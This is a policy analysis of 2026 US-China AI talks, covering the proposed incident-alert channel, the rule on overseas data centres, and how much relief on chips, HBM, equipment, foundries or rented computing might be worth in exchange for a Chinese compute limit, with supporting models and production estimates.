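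AI became a formal subject of the talks in September. On the 20th, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes those controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

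Greer's statement is the closest thing to a public American position on trading chips for AI limits. The administration had been willing to discuss chips in trade talks and was now willing to discuss AI risks, but it kept the two subjects separate. Neither government appears ever to have publicly offered or requested relief from chip controls in exchange for a limit on compute.

Trump didn't want much from the AI talks either. On the day of the White House meeting, he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi publicly urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs.

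Trump objects to slowing AI development because he thinks it would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Someone who believes this will see a compute limit that binds both countries as an American concession, and chip relief would look like a second one.

The summit produced no major breakthrough. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the statements both governments issued on 26 September. The governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also extended the trade truce, which was due to end on 10 November, by two months. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two sides kept working on American complaints about the supply of rare earths.

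A government commits to much less by joining an incident channel than by accepting a compute limit. Neither country has to disclose how many chips it has or stop any training run, and each can decide what counts as an incident. The channel could still be useful to a later agreement, because inspectors who found something suspicious would need a quick way to ask the other government about it.

### The rule on overseas data centres

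On 16 November 2026, just before the next meeting, BIS tightened the controls by issuing its rule on the advanced American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold for a data centre's service to companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, to count as "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across all the chips that serve them.

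That is about 760 H200s. Running continuously for 90 days on 16-bit numbers, they would complete just under 6 × 10^24 operations, a little more than half the training threshold in the EU AI Act. The hardware threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones that share work, so a company could stay below it by renting smaller amounts at several unconnected sites. That would suit inference better than a large training run, which depends on fast links between chips.

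Existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to be transit points for chips going to China.

The United States has in effect capped how much American computing power Chinese companies can rent in one place without its permission. It did this without China's agreement and got nothing from China in return. The rule does not apply to chips inside China, which a negotiated limit would have to cover.

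The events that led to the rule also included a less visible kind of relief. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company.

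Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments responded that Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024. If Trump is right, Washington was easing its controls by not enforcing them and got only a calmer relationship in exchange. China couldn't have been expected to offer anything more for a concession that nobody had announced.

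The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent is also one of the main negotiators with China, so the official who would have to negotiate a trade of chips for compute limits already has a large say over both.

### Shenzhen and "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Accounts that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI come from an NBC interview with Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump thought at least minimum guardrails would be good, but that he and Xi hadn't discussed what the term meant.

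China's official account doesn't use the phrase. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the version from the state news agency Xinhua. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control. Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua doesn't mention chips or any limit on training.

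The most specific result was the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent described the next day. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement also doesn't limit the size of the models either country can train.

On 19 November, the day of the meeting, Trump also limited what "guardrails" could mean. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports his opposition to international rules, and BigGo Finance adds that he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology. A binding cap on compute would be hard to reconcile with those statements.

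It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen doesn't mention an AI dialogue, which the leaders might have been expected to welcome there.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, but Reuters, in an article carried by AsiaOne, expected its survival to depend on the Miami meeting. The tariff cuts are also unfinished. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two governments might start there to build trust. That would be a reasonable start, but a year of trading concessions on farm goods and tariffs has not brought them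 closer on AI or chip controls.

### China's own export controls

Rare earths changed the balance in these talks because China restricts rare-earth magnets that American factories can't readily buy elsewhere. The United States restricts chips that China can't yet make in sufficient quantity or quality. Both governments use licences, so they can slow or speed up deliveries without changing the law.

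China has also kept much of this leverage after trading it. In November 2025 the White House announced that the Chinese mineral controls were effectively over, but in September 2026 it was still trying to get rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", and the dispute remained open after Shenzhen. The United States could see that deliveries were too low, but that wasn't enough to fix the problem. A compute limit would pose the same difficulty even if inspectors could detect every breach.

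The greater obstacle to a compute deal may be that China can get relief through easier concessions. In 2025 it obtained relief by restoring exports it had restricted, which meant giving up very little. A ceiling on training runs would slow its progress in a technology that its leaders consider essential. As long as the United States grants relief in return for magnet exports and soybean purchases, China has little reason to offer a compute limit instead. To get one, the United States would have to refuse the easier concessions, which it could do more easily if its factories had another source of magnets.

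## What relief on chips, memory, equipment and foundries is worth

Washington would have to offer China more for a compute limit than it gave for magnets and soybeans. It could ease controls on finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chipmaking equipment, orders at foreign foundries, or computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It matters how much Beijing wants each offer, how quickly it adds compute, whether it leaves China better able to make its own chips, and whether Washington can take it back.

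The amounts below are in H100-equivalents, which count chips by their arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one because it matches the H100's arithmetic speed and differs mainly in memory. For scale, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated from demand that China has about 2.8 million, and a separate estimate was nearly the same. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Huawei's entire 2026 production to add about 880,000.

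### Finished chips

H200 deliveries to China were slow, even though relief on finished chips should take effect quickly, since a chip needs only a server, a building and electricity. Trump announced the sales in December 2025, but *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that very few of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August.

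By then Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. The combined maximum of a million chips would have increased China's compute by more than a third. But Beijing's import licences required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that this meant keeping the chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

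By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then said the company had stopped shipping the chips, but did not explain why.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, equivalent to about 80,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each. But if the 600,000 figure is right, Beijing rather than Washington was holding up chips equal to a fifth of China's existing compute.

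More H200s would therefore be a weak offer to the Chinese government, although Chinese users want them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) describes traders stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips on the grey market and a university with military ties buying H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist. Beijing might be more interested in a newer chip, such as a Blackwell.

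A large offer would also be awkward in the United States, because the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires exporters to certify that chips for China won't use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.

Washington can't take back chips once they are delivered. Chung, in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, calls their sale a transfer of permanent capability. "Permanent" slightly overstates it, since chips fail and fall behind newer ones, but they could easily outlast the agreement that allowed their sale.

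### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI considers HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips it expects Huawei to make in 2026, half use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest depend on HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 contain Chinese-made HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, or nearly 200 times as much computing power in total.

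If Washington licensed a million memory stacks, they would be enough for at most 125,000 Ascend 910C chips, each of which needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks. The newer Ascend 950DT needs only four stacks, but each has to hold at least 24 gigabytes and be of a faster generation. The table uses Epoch AI's memory price of $15 per gigabyte and assumes an H200 costs $30,000.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT |
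|---|---|---|
| Stacks per chip | 8 × 16 GB | 4 × 24 GB |
| Most chips a million stacks can supply | 125,000 | 250,000 |
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 99,000 | 126,000 |
| Cost of the stacks | $240 million | $360 million |
| H200s for the same money | 8,000 | 12,000 |

If a fifth of packages fail in assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, the memory supports eight to ten times as much compute as H200s of equal value. The ratio would fall if memory cost more than $15, a figure Epoch AI calls very conservative, but even at several times that price HBM would support more compute per dollar than H200s.

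That comparison overstates HBM's advantage, however, because it leaves out the cost of the rest of the chip. TrendForce reports that a 910C board now costs more than 110,000 yuan, or about $16,000. The 100,000 working 910Cs from a million stacks would therefore cost about $1.6 billion, enough to buy 53,000 H200s. The 910Cs would give China 79,000 H100-equivalents, about one and a half times the 53,000 it would get from the H200s, and Nvidia's better software would reduce that advantage further in practice. The larger difference is in who gets paid. If China bought H200s, all of the money would go to Nvidia and its suppliers. If it bought HBM, about $240 million would go to foreign memory makers and most of the rest would stay in China.

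Imported memory could add compute within months. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to go from starting an HBM wafer to finishing a Huawei Ascend chip, and importing finished HBM stacks would skip part of that process. The next constraint would be logic dies, which do the arithmetic. Many of the logic dies in the Ascend 910C came from TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpiles in 2026, after which the Chinese foundry SMIC would have to make nearly all of the dies.

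Huawei could benefit from more memory even without extra compute dies. Its 950PR and 950DT chips use the same compute die, but the 950PR has slower memory, so while it is good at reading a user's prompt, it is poor at generating the answer. Three million memory stacks would be enough to turn all 750,000 of the 950PRs planned for 2026 into 950DTs, with memory two and a half times as fast. China's total in H100-equivalents wouldn't change, so a compute limit that counted only arithmetic performance would miss the improvement.

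Withdrawing HBM relief would take effect slowly. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before the American controls took effect, and Huawei was still building chips with them in 2026. Under an open-ended licence, China could stockpile again. If deliveries were small, regular and matched to what Huawei could package, China would feel a cut-off much sooner.

### A gift to Huawei, or a way to keep China dependent

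Beijing wants HBM because the controls hamper Huawei's own AI chips, according to Deccan Herald, and critics oppose selling it for the same reason. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) cited an insider who told the Financial Times that easing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". SMIC would gain because Huawei would order more dies from it. RANE, a risk intelligence firm, pointed out that Huawei's 910B and 910C already beat Nvidia's H20 at arithmetic and fell short mainly in memory speed, which HBM would fix.

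Wider use of Ascend chips would also improve Huawei's software. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips move their work to Ascend, find its faults and help Huawei correct them. Extra memory would speed up that cycle.

The best argument for selling finished American chips to China is that it might slow the country's shift to domestic ones. A developer with enough H200s has little reason to rewrite its code for Huawei's Ascend chips, and a company that relies on Nvidia has more to lose if Washington stops the supply. Switching is also difficult. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

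AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) disputes a broader version of the argument, that countries buying American chips also come to rely on American AI models. It reports that 100 of 103 Chinese models from 2024 were trained on American hardware, yet they compete with American models. Nvidia chips will run anyone's models. This makes them different from Huawei's 5G equipment, whose success supporters of chip exports often cite, because buyers of that equipment also have to take Huawei's software.

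That is a good argument against a policy of winning market share. It matters less for a compute deal, for which Washington would only need China to depend on the chips.

The bigger problem is that Beijing recognizes the risk of depending on US chips and is trying to limit it. Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in 2024, more than twice as many as Huawei's competing 910B. In 2025, according to RANE, regulators wrote to leading companies to ask why they were using the H20 and ordered them not to use it for government or security work. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 went further. Chung expects China to pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States sells, and the past two years support that. US chip sales probably delay the buyers' switch to Ascend, but only for as long as Beijing allows the imports.

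### Chipmaking equipment

Equipment adds compute more slowly than anything else Washington could offer. The supplier has to build and deliver the machine, the chipmaker has to install and tune it, and the first wafers then take months to become finished chips.

The value of relief on equipment depends heavily on which machines it covers. The most advanced lithography machines would be the largest concession, because Epoch AI expects that without them SMIC will get no further than 5-nanometre-class chips this decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

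Less spectacular machines could also help, by reducing defects. A simple model of chip manufacturing gives:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

For illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, only about 35 percent of the 400-square-millimetre dies in an Ascend 950 would work. If better tools halved the defects, about 59 percent would work, and SMIC would get two-thirds more good dies from the same wafers. Those dies would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though, so in the near term Huawei would gain more from machines that make HBM.

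US export controls cover some of the machines used to make stacked memory, including those that deposit metal in the vertical connections between layers. They mostly don't cover the machines that bond one layer of silicon to another, and Chinese buyers accounted for 45 percent of sales at Besi, a leading maker, in the last quarter of 2025. Washington can't offer relief on equipment China already buys freely. The same goes for older lithography machines, which suppliers may sell to China as long as the buyer doesn't use them for advanced chips. Chung reports that, according to some industry experts, these machines can still make Huawei's 7-nanometre Ascend chips.

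No one can take back chipmaking equipment once it is in a Chinese factory, or the experience engineers have gained from running it, so the remaining leverage is maintenance. According to the Rhodium Group, ASML and Tokyo Electron still service machinery that SMIC relies on. If they stopped servicing it and supplying spare parts, output would decline gradually rather than end. Washington would need Dutch and Japanese cooperation to cut off that support.

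### Foundry access

A licence for TSMC to make Huawei's processors would give Huawei roughly twice the transistor density it can get from SMIC, without any new machines in China. Huawei's earlier orders from TSMC through other firms are a partial precedent. One of those firms, Sophgo, obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers for Huawei in 2024, and Huawei was still using TSMC dies in its best chip in 2025.

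An existing TSMC design could go back into production fairly quickly, but a new one for a more advanced process would probably take more than a year. A shortage of HBM would then hold up the dies, as it does now. Access to foundries and access to HBM are therefore worth much more together than apart. China is already strong in packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, so with foreign dies and foreign HBM it would have nearly everything it needs for a competitive chip.

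Washington has recently tightened its foundry rules. Foundries must presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Restoring the earlier options would be a small concession that helped Chinese designers of ordinary processors, while letting TSMC make Huawei's Ascend chips would be a very large one.

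The dependence argument is stronger for foundry access than for finished chips. Huawei would improve as a designer, but it would rely on a factory in Taiwan, and SMIC would lose orders it needs for practice. A chip designed for TSMC's process couldn't easily be moved to SMIC if the supply stopped. For the same reasons, Beijing may not want foundry access very much. The Chinese requests that became public in 2025 were for memory and chip-design software, and RANE expected China to ask for chipmaking machines next.

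### Rented computing

Chinese companies already rent advanced chips through foreign cloud providers. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to rent 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion, according to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. That is more than 40 times the amount of computing that now requires a licence. Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. Nobody knows the total, but King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60 percent.

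Tan warned in May 2026 that the United States could cut off this access only once, and that doing so early would give up leverage for later. The November rule cut it off, but the United States can now offer to restore it through BIS licenses.

The compute would arrive almost immediately if the data centres still had room. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that thousands of Nvidia B300s have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many originally meant for Chinese customers, and that rental prices have fallen about 7 percent in a month. But Asian data centres are already looking for American tenants. If they find them, compute licensed in late 2027 would have to wait for new construction.

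A cloud operator can close an account in minutes, but ending access under the law and the contracts takes longer. Chinese customers have often booked for five to seven years, and existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, which is long enough to finish a large training run. No one can take back a model that a customer has already trained and downloaded.

New supply dried up much faster. A week after the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia chips were reportedly refusing to supply any cloud firm that would rent even part of the capacity to Chinese customers, which is stricter than the rule required. Sellers that cautious may not resume sales as soon as Washington grants a licence, so restoring access could take longer than cutting it off did.

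Chinese AI companies clearly value rented chips. When they feared new restrictions in early November, a major cloud provider discussed locking in overseas capacity, and others contacted data centres about reserving it. Beijing has threatened countermeasures over the rule. Still, renting doesn't help Chinese factories, and Beijing has just seen this kind of access shrink within days. Washington can offer it safely because it is easy to cut off, but China would concede less for it for the same reason.

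### Ranking the offers

In this table, 1 is the best offer for each purpose and 5 the worst.

| Offer | Most wanted by Beijing | Fastest to add compute | Builds least Chinese capacity | Easiest to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chipmaking equipment | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Foundry access | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Rented computing | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finished chips | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

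The column on what Beijing wants is the least certain. HBM ranks first because Chinese officials reportedly asked for it, but they might privately prefer the best lithography machines. Finished chips rank low because of how Beijing treated the H200. Foundry access ranks above HBM for withdrawal because SMIC's dies are a poor substitute for TSMC's, although China could stockpile HBM or TSMC's dies.

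If Washington cares most about being able to withdraw the relief, it should offer rented computing and expect only a modest commitment in return. To get a serious limit on Chinese training runs, it would probably have to offer HBM. It could keep some control by licensing a few months' supply at a time, but every chip Huawei finished with that memory would stay in China.

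## How Chinese chipmaking changes the value of the offer

A licence for American chips or memory is worth less to China if it can get the compute some other way. The value of relief is therefore how much more compute China could obtain with it than without it over the life of the deal. China's outside option, if it gets no relief, is to make its own chips, smuggle in foreign ones and rent computing overseas.

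### A model of decaying leverage

Suppose US companies supply 100 units of computing power a year, Chinese factories supply 2, and Washington offers relief worth 5 percent of US supply. China would get 7 units a year instead of 2, so relief would multiply its supply by 3.5. In general:

multiple = 1 + (relief ÷ Chinese supply without relief)

Now let US supply double every year for three years while relief stays at 5 percent of it.

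| | US supply | Chinese output | Relief | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| After three years, if Chinese output doubles yearly | 800 | 16 | 40 | 3.5 |
| After three years, if Chinese output triples yearly | 800 | 54 | 40 | 1.7 |

The relief on offer grows from 5 units to 40 in both cases. But if Chinese output triples each year, China's own factories eventually supply more than the relief would, so China loses much less by refusing the deal. US leverage declines only if Chinese supply grows faster than the relief on offer.

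The example assumes somewhat cautious growth in US supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

A fixed amount of relief loses its value much sooner. If relief stayed at 5 units while Chinese output tripled each year, the multiple after three years would be only 1.1. Washington would do better to define relief as a share of US supply.

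John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed a limit of that kind in a December 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he asked for a rolling cap on China's total AI compute at 10 percent of American capacity. Applied to yearly supply in the example, the cap would leave room for 8 units of imports today. If Chinese output tripled each year, that room would be gone by the fourth year, when China's own 162 units would exceed the cap of 160. Moolenaar wants the cap as a restriction, but if the United States offered China imports up to the cap, the offer could lose its value quite quickly.

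The example also leaves out smuggling and renting. If China got another 3 units that way today, relief would only double its supply, from 5 units to 10. Stricter enforcement therefore makes relief more valuable to China, even if Washington offers no more of it.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. About 480,000 of them arrived in 2025, more than half of what Huawei is likely to produce in 2026.

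Epoch AI combined two estimates of total smuggling, one based on cases in which chips left legitimate suppliers and the other on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. Public allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them in cases involving Megaspeed and employees of the server maker Supermicro. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent, so its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

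Customs records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Rented chips may matter more for the most advanced models. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy. Export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens suggested that some of the training may have happened in data centres outside China.

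This part of the outside option shrank in November 2026. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that early in the month Nvidia told its cloud customers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. The US rule on overseas data centres followed, and the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Not all of that revenue would have come from computing for Chinese customers, but the forecast suggests how much computing China may have lost. Relief from the controls therefore became more valuable to China that month, even though Chinese chipmaking hadn't changed.

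### What Chinese factories can make

McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as all US chip designers combined. His *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares only Huawei and Nvidia. It put Huawei's output at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

The two estimates for 2026 are compatible because Nvidia is far from the only American supplier. Epoch AI expects 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2026, just under 4 percent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's expected total for the year.

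About 380,000 of Huawei's 880,000 come from chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory. As the stockpile runs out, output will depend heavily on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI uses forecasts in which CXMT devotes 5,000 silicon wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

That growth may be behind schedule. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying where it came from. In September, Epoch AI had assumed that Chinese HBM would supply about 240,000 Ascend chips this year. A Chinese supplier may be further along than it has disclosed, or Huawei may still be using foreign parts. If Huawei is using foreign parts, China's alternative to a deal is weaker than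 its shipments suggest.

SMIC's yields also limit China's chip output. The Ascend 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each. For the Ascend 950, which relies more on SMIC, Huawei cut the die size to about 400 square millimetres. Under Epoch AI's yield assumption, the smaller size raises the share of working dies from about 18 percent to 35 percent. These percentages are modelled estimates, and *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that China will keep its real yields and capacity secret.

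Huawei is bringing out new designs faster. It plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Ma (*China's chip push gains momentum*, 2026) notes that the 960DT is three quarters ahead of its original target and sees a growing ability to innovate throughout the supply chain.

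An earlier launch may not mean more compute. Huawei wants each of its next two generations to double performance, but the 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, and the process expected for the 970 is only about 20 percent denser. Most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon in each package, so each chip uses more of SMIC's wafer area. Even if Huawei succeeds, the 970 will roughly match Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after Nvidia released it.

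China's best hope of making denser chips is to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Without one, SMIC has to form each fine pattern through several exposures on older machines, which is slow and expensive. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed for 5-nanometre production by 2026 and volume manufacturing by 2027. In September 2026, Epoch AI said it didn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

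Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* offers a partial check on this, using satellite images and data on cooling equipment and chips to track a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The site's estimated capacity rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI expects slower growth after that, to 141,000 by early 2028. The existing buildings use Ascend 910B and 910C chips, so the site's rapid growth is weak evidence of what China can do without foreign parts.

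Another Inner Mongolian data centre, possibly used by ByteDance, is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it has 123,000 H100-equivalents and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. Expanding that far with the 910C would take about 335,000 more chips, over three-quarters of the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the site will probably need newer chips or more time.

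### When US leverage might peak

Epoch AI's production estimates can replace the invented numbers in the model. The table assumes relief equal to 5 percent of Nvidia's output and counts only Huawei's supply on the Chinese side. Amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents a year.

| Year and assumptions | Nvidia | Huawei | Relief | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, with stockpiled and smuggled memory | 23 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 2.3 |
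| 2028, with Chinese HBM only | 100 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2030, rapid Chinese growth, Nvidia stuck at its 2028 level | 100 | 15 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2030, rapid Chinese growth, Nvidia growing 2.5 times a year | 625 | 15 | 31 | 3.1 |

On these figures, US leverage rises until about 2028 and then falls. It rises at first because Huawei loses its foreign stockpile while Nvidia keeps growing. The 2030 figure of 15 million is the middle of Epoch AI's range in an optimistic scenario, in which China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026.

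This weakens the argument that Washington must trade the controls now because they lose value every year. They may gain value for two years first, but that depends on keeping foreign memory out of China and on which memory Huawei uses. If Huawei kept making as many chips with slower, non-HBM memory as it plans to make in 2026, the multiple for 2028 would be 4.6 instead of 6.

Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM nearly triples each year, from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under a million in 2028, while Nvidia's output roughly doubles. If only these Huawei chips are counted, the multiple falls from more than 10 to about 6. Under the same forecast, leverage therefore shrinks if the stockpile is treated as already gone but grows if it is counted.

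Far more generous relief, such as allowing sales of Nvidia's B30A to China, would have a larger effect. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 with no exports and no smuggling, but less than four times as much if B30A sales were allowed. That implies China's supply would be at least six times as large with the exports, even if every exported chip would otherwise have gone to an American customer.

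### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of China's position relative to the United States range from 2 percent to about a third.

| Source | What it compares | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Computing power produced in 2026 | 2% |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI | Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | About 14% |
| CSIS | Number of AI chips at the end of 2025 | About 32% |

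Much of the gap comes from counting different things. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China, counting all chips equally. Its Chinese total included 1.9 million H20s and similar chips. An H20 has less than a sixth of an H100's arithmetic performance, so 1.9 million of them would equal about 290,000 H100s. McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the key measure is total computing power, which depends on both the number and quality of chips, because developers can combine weaker chips up to a point.

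China's share of existing AI compute is much larger than its share of new output because it has bought, smuggled and stockpiled far more chips than it has made. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

Estimates of chip ownership differ in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out smuggled chips, and CSIS leaves out both smuggled chips and rented foreign computing. ChinaTalk includes both in its estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

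Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM would amount to about half a percent of Nvidia's 2026 output in H100-equivalents, but 1.4 percent when measured by memory bandwidth.

Chinese official figures usually give computing power in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second, which are hard to interpret without knowing the length of the numbers being processed. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, puts Inner Mongolia's AI computing power at 277 exaflops, about 17 percent of the national total. That equals about 280,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, but half as many if it refers to 8-bit numbers. If negotiators agreed on a cap in exaflops without specifying the number length, they could disagree by a factor of two about how many chips it allowed.

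CSIS also questions whether national chip totals are the right comparison. It argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, and that it could already match training runs using about 100,000 chips. If so, relief might add little to China's best model in the short term. CSIS expects a leading model to require millions of chips by 2030, when China could no longer make up for a national shortage by concentrating its chips.

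### Why Beijing turns away permitted chips

Chinese companies badly want Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market at the end of October, three times its price a year earlier. That is roughly $109,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US controls, worth over $35 billion in total at list price.

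Beijing still kept most of the H200s out. It had told companies in 2025 not to buy Nvidia chips, and when Washington allowed the H200, Chinese customs officials initially blocked it. In July 2026 officials reportedly told leading companies that they could buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) cites analysts who said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while remaining focused on self-sufficiency.

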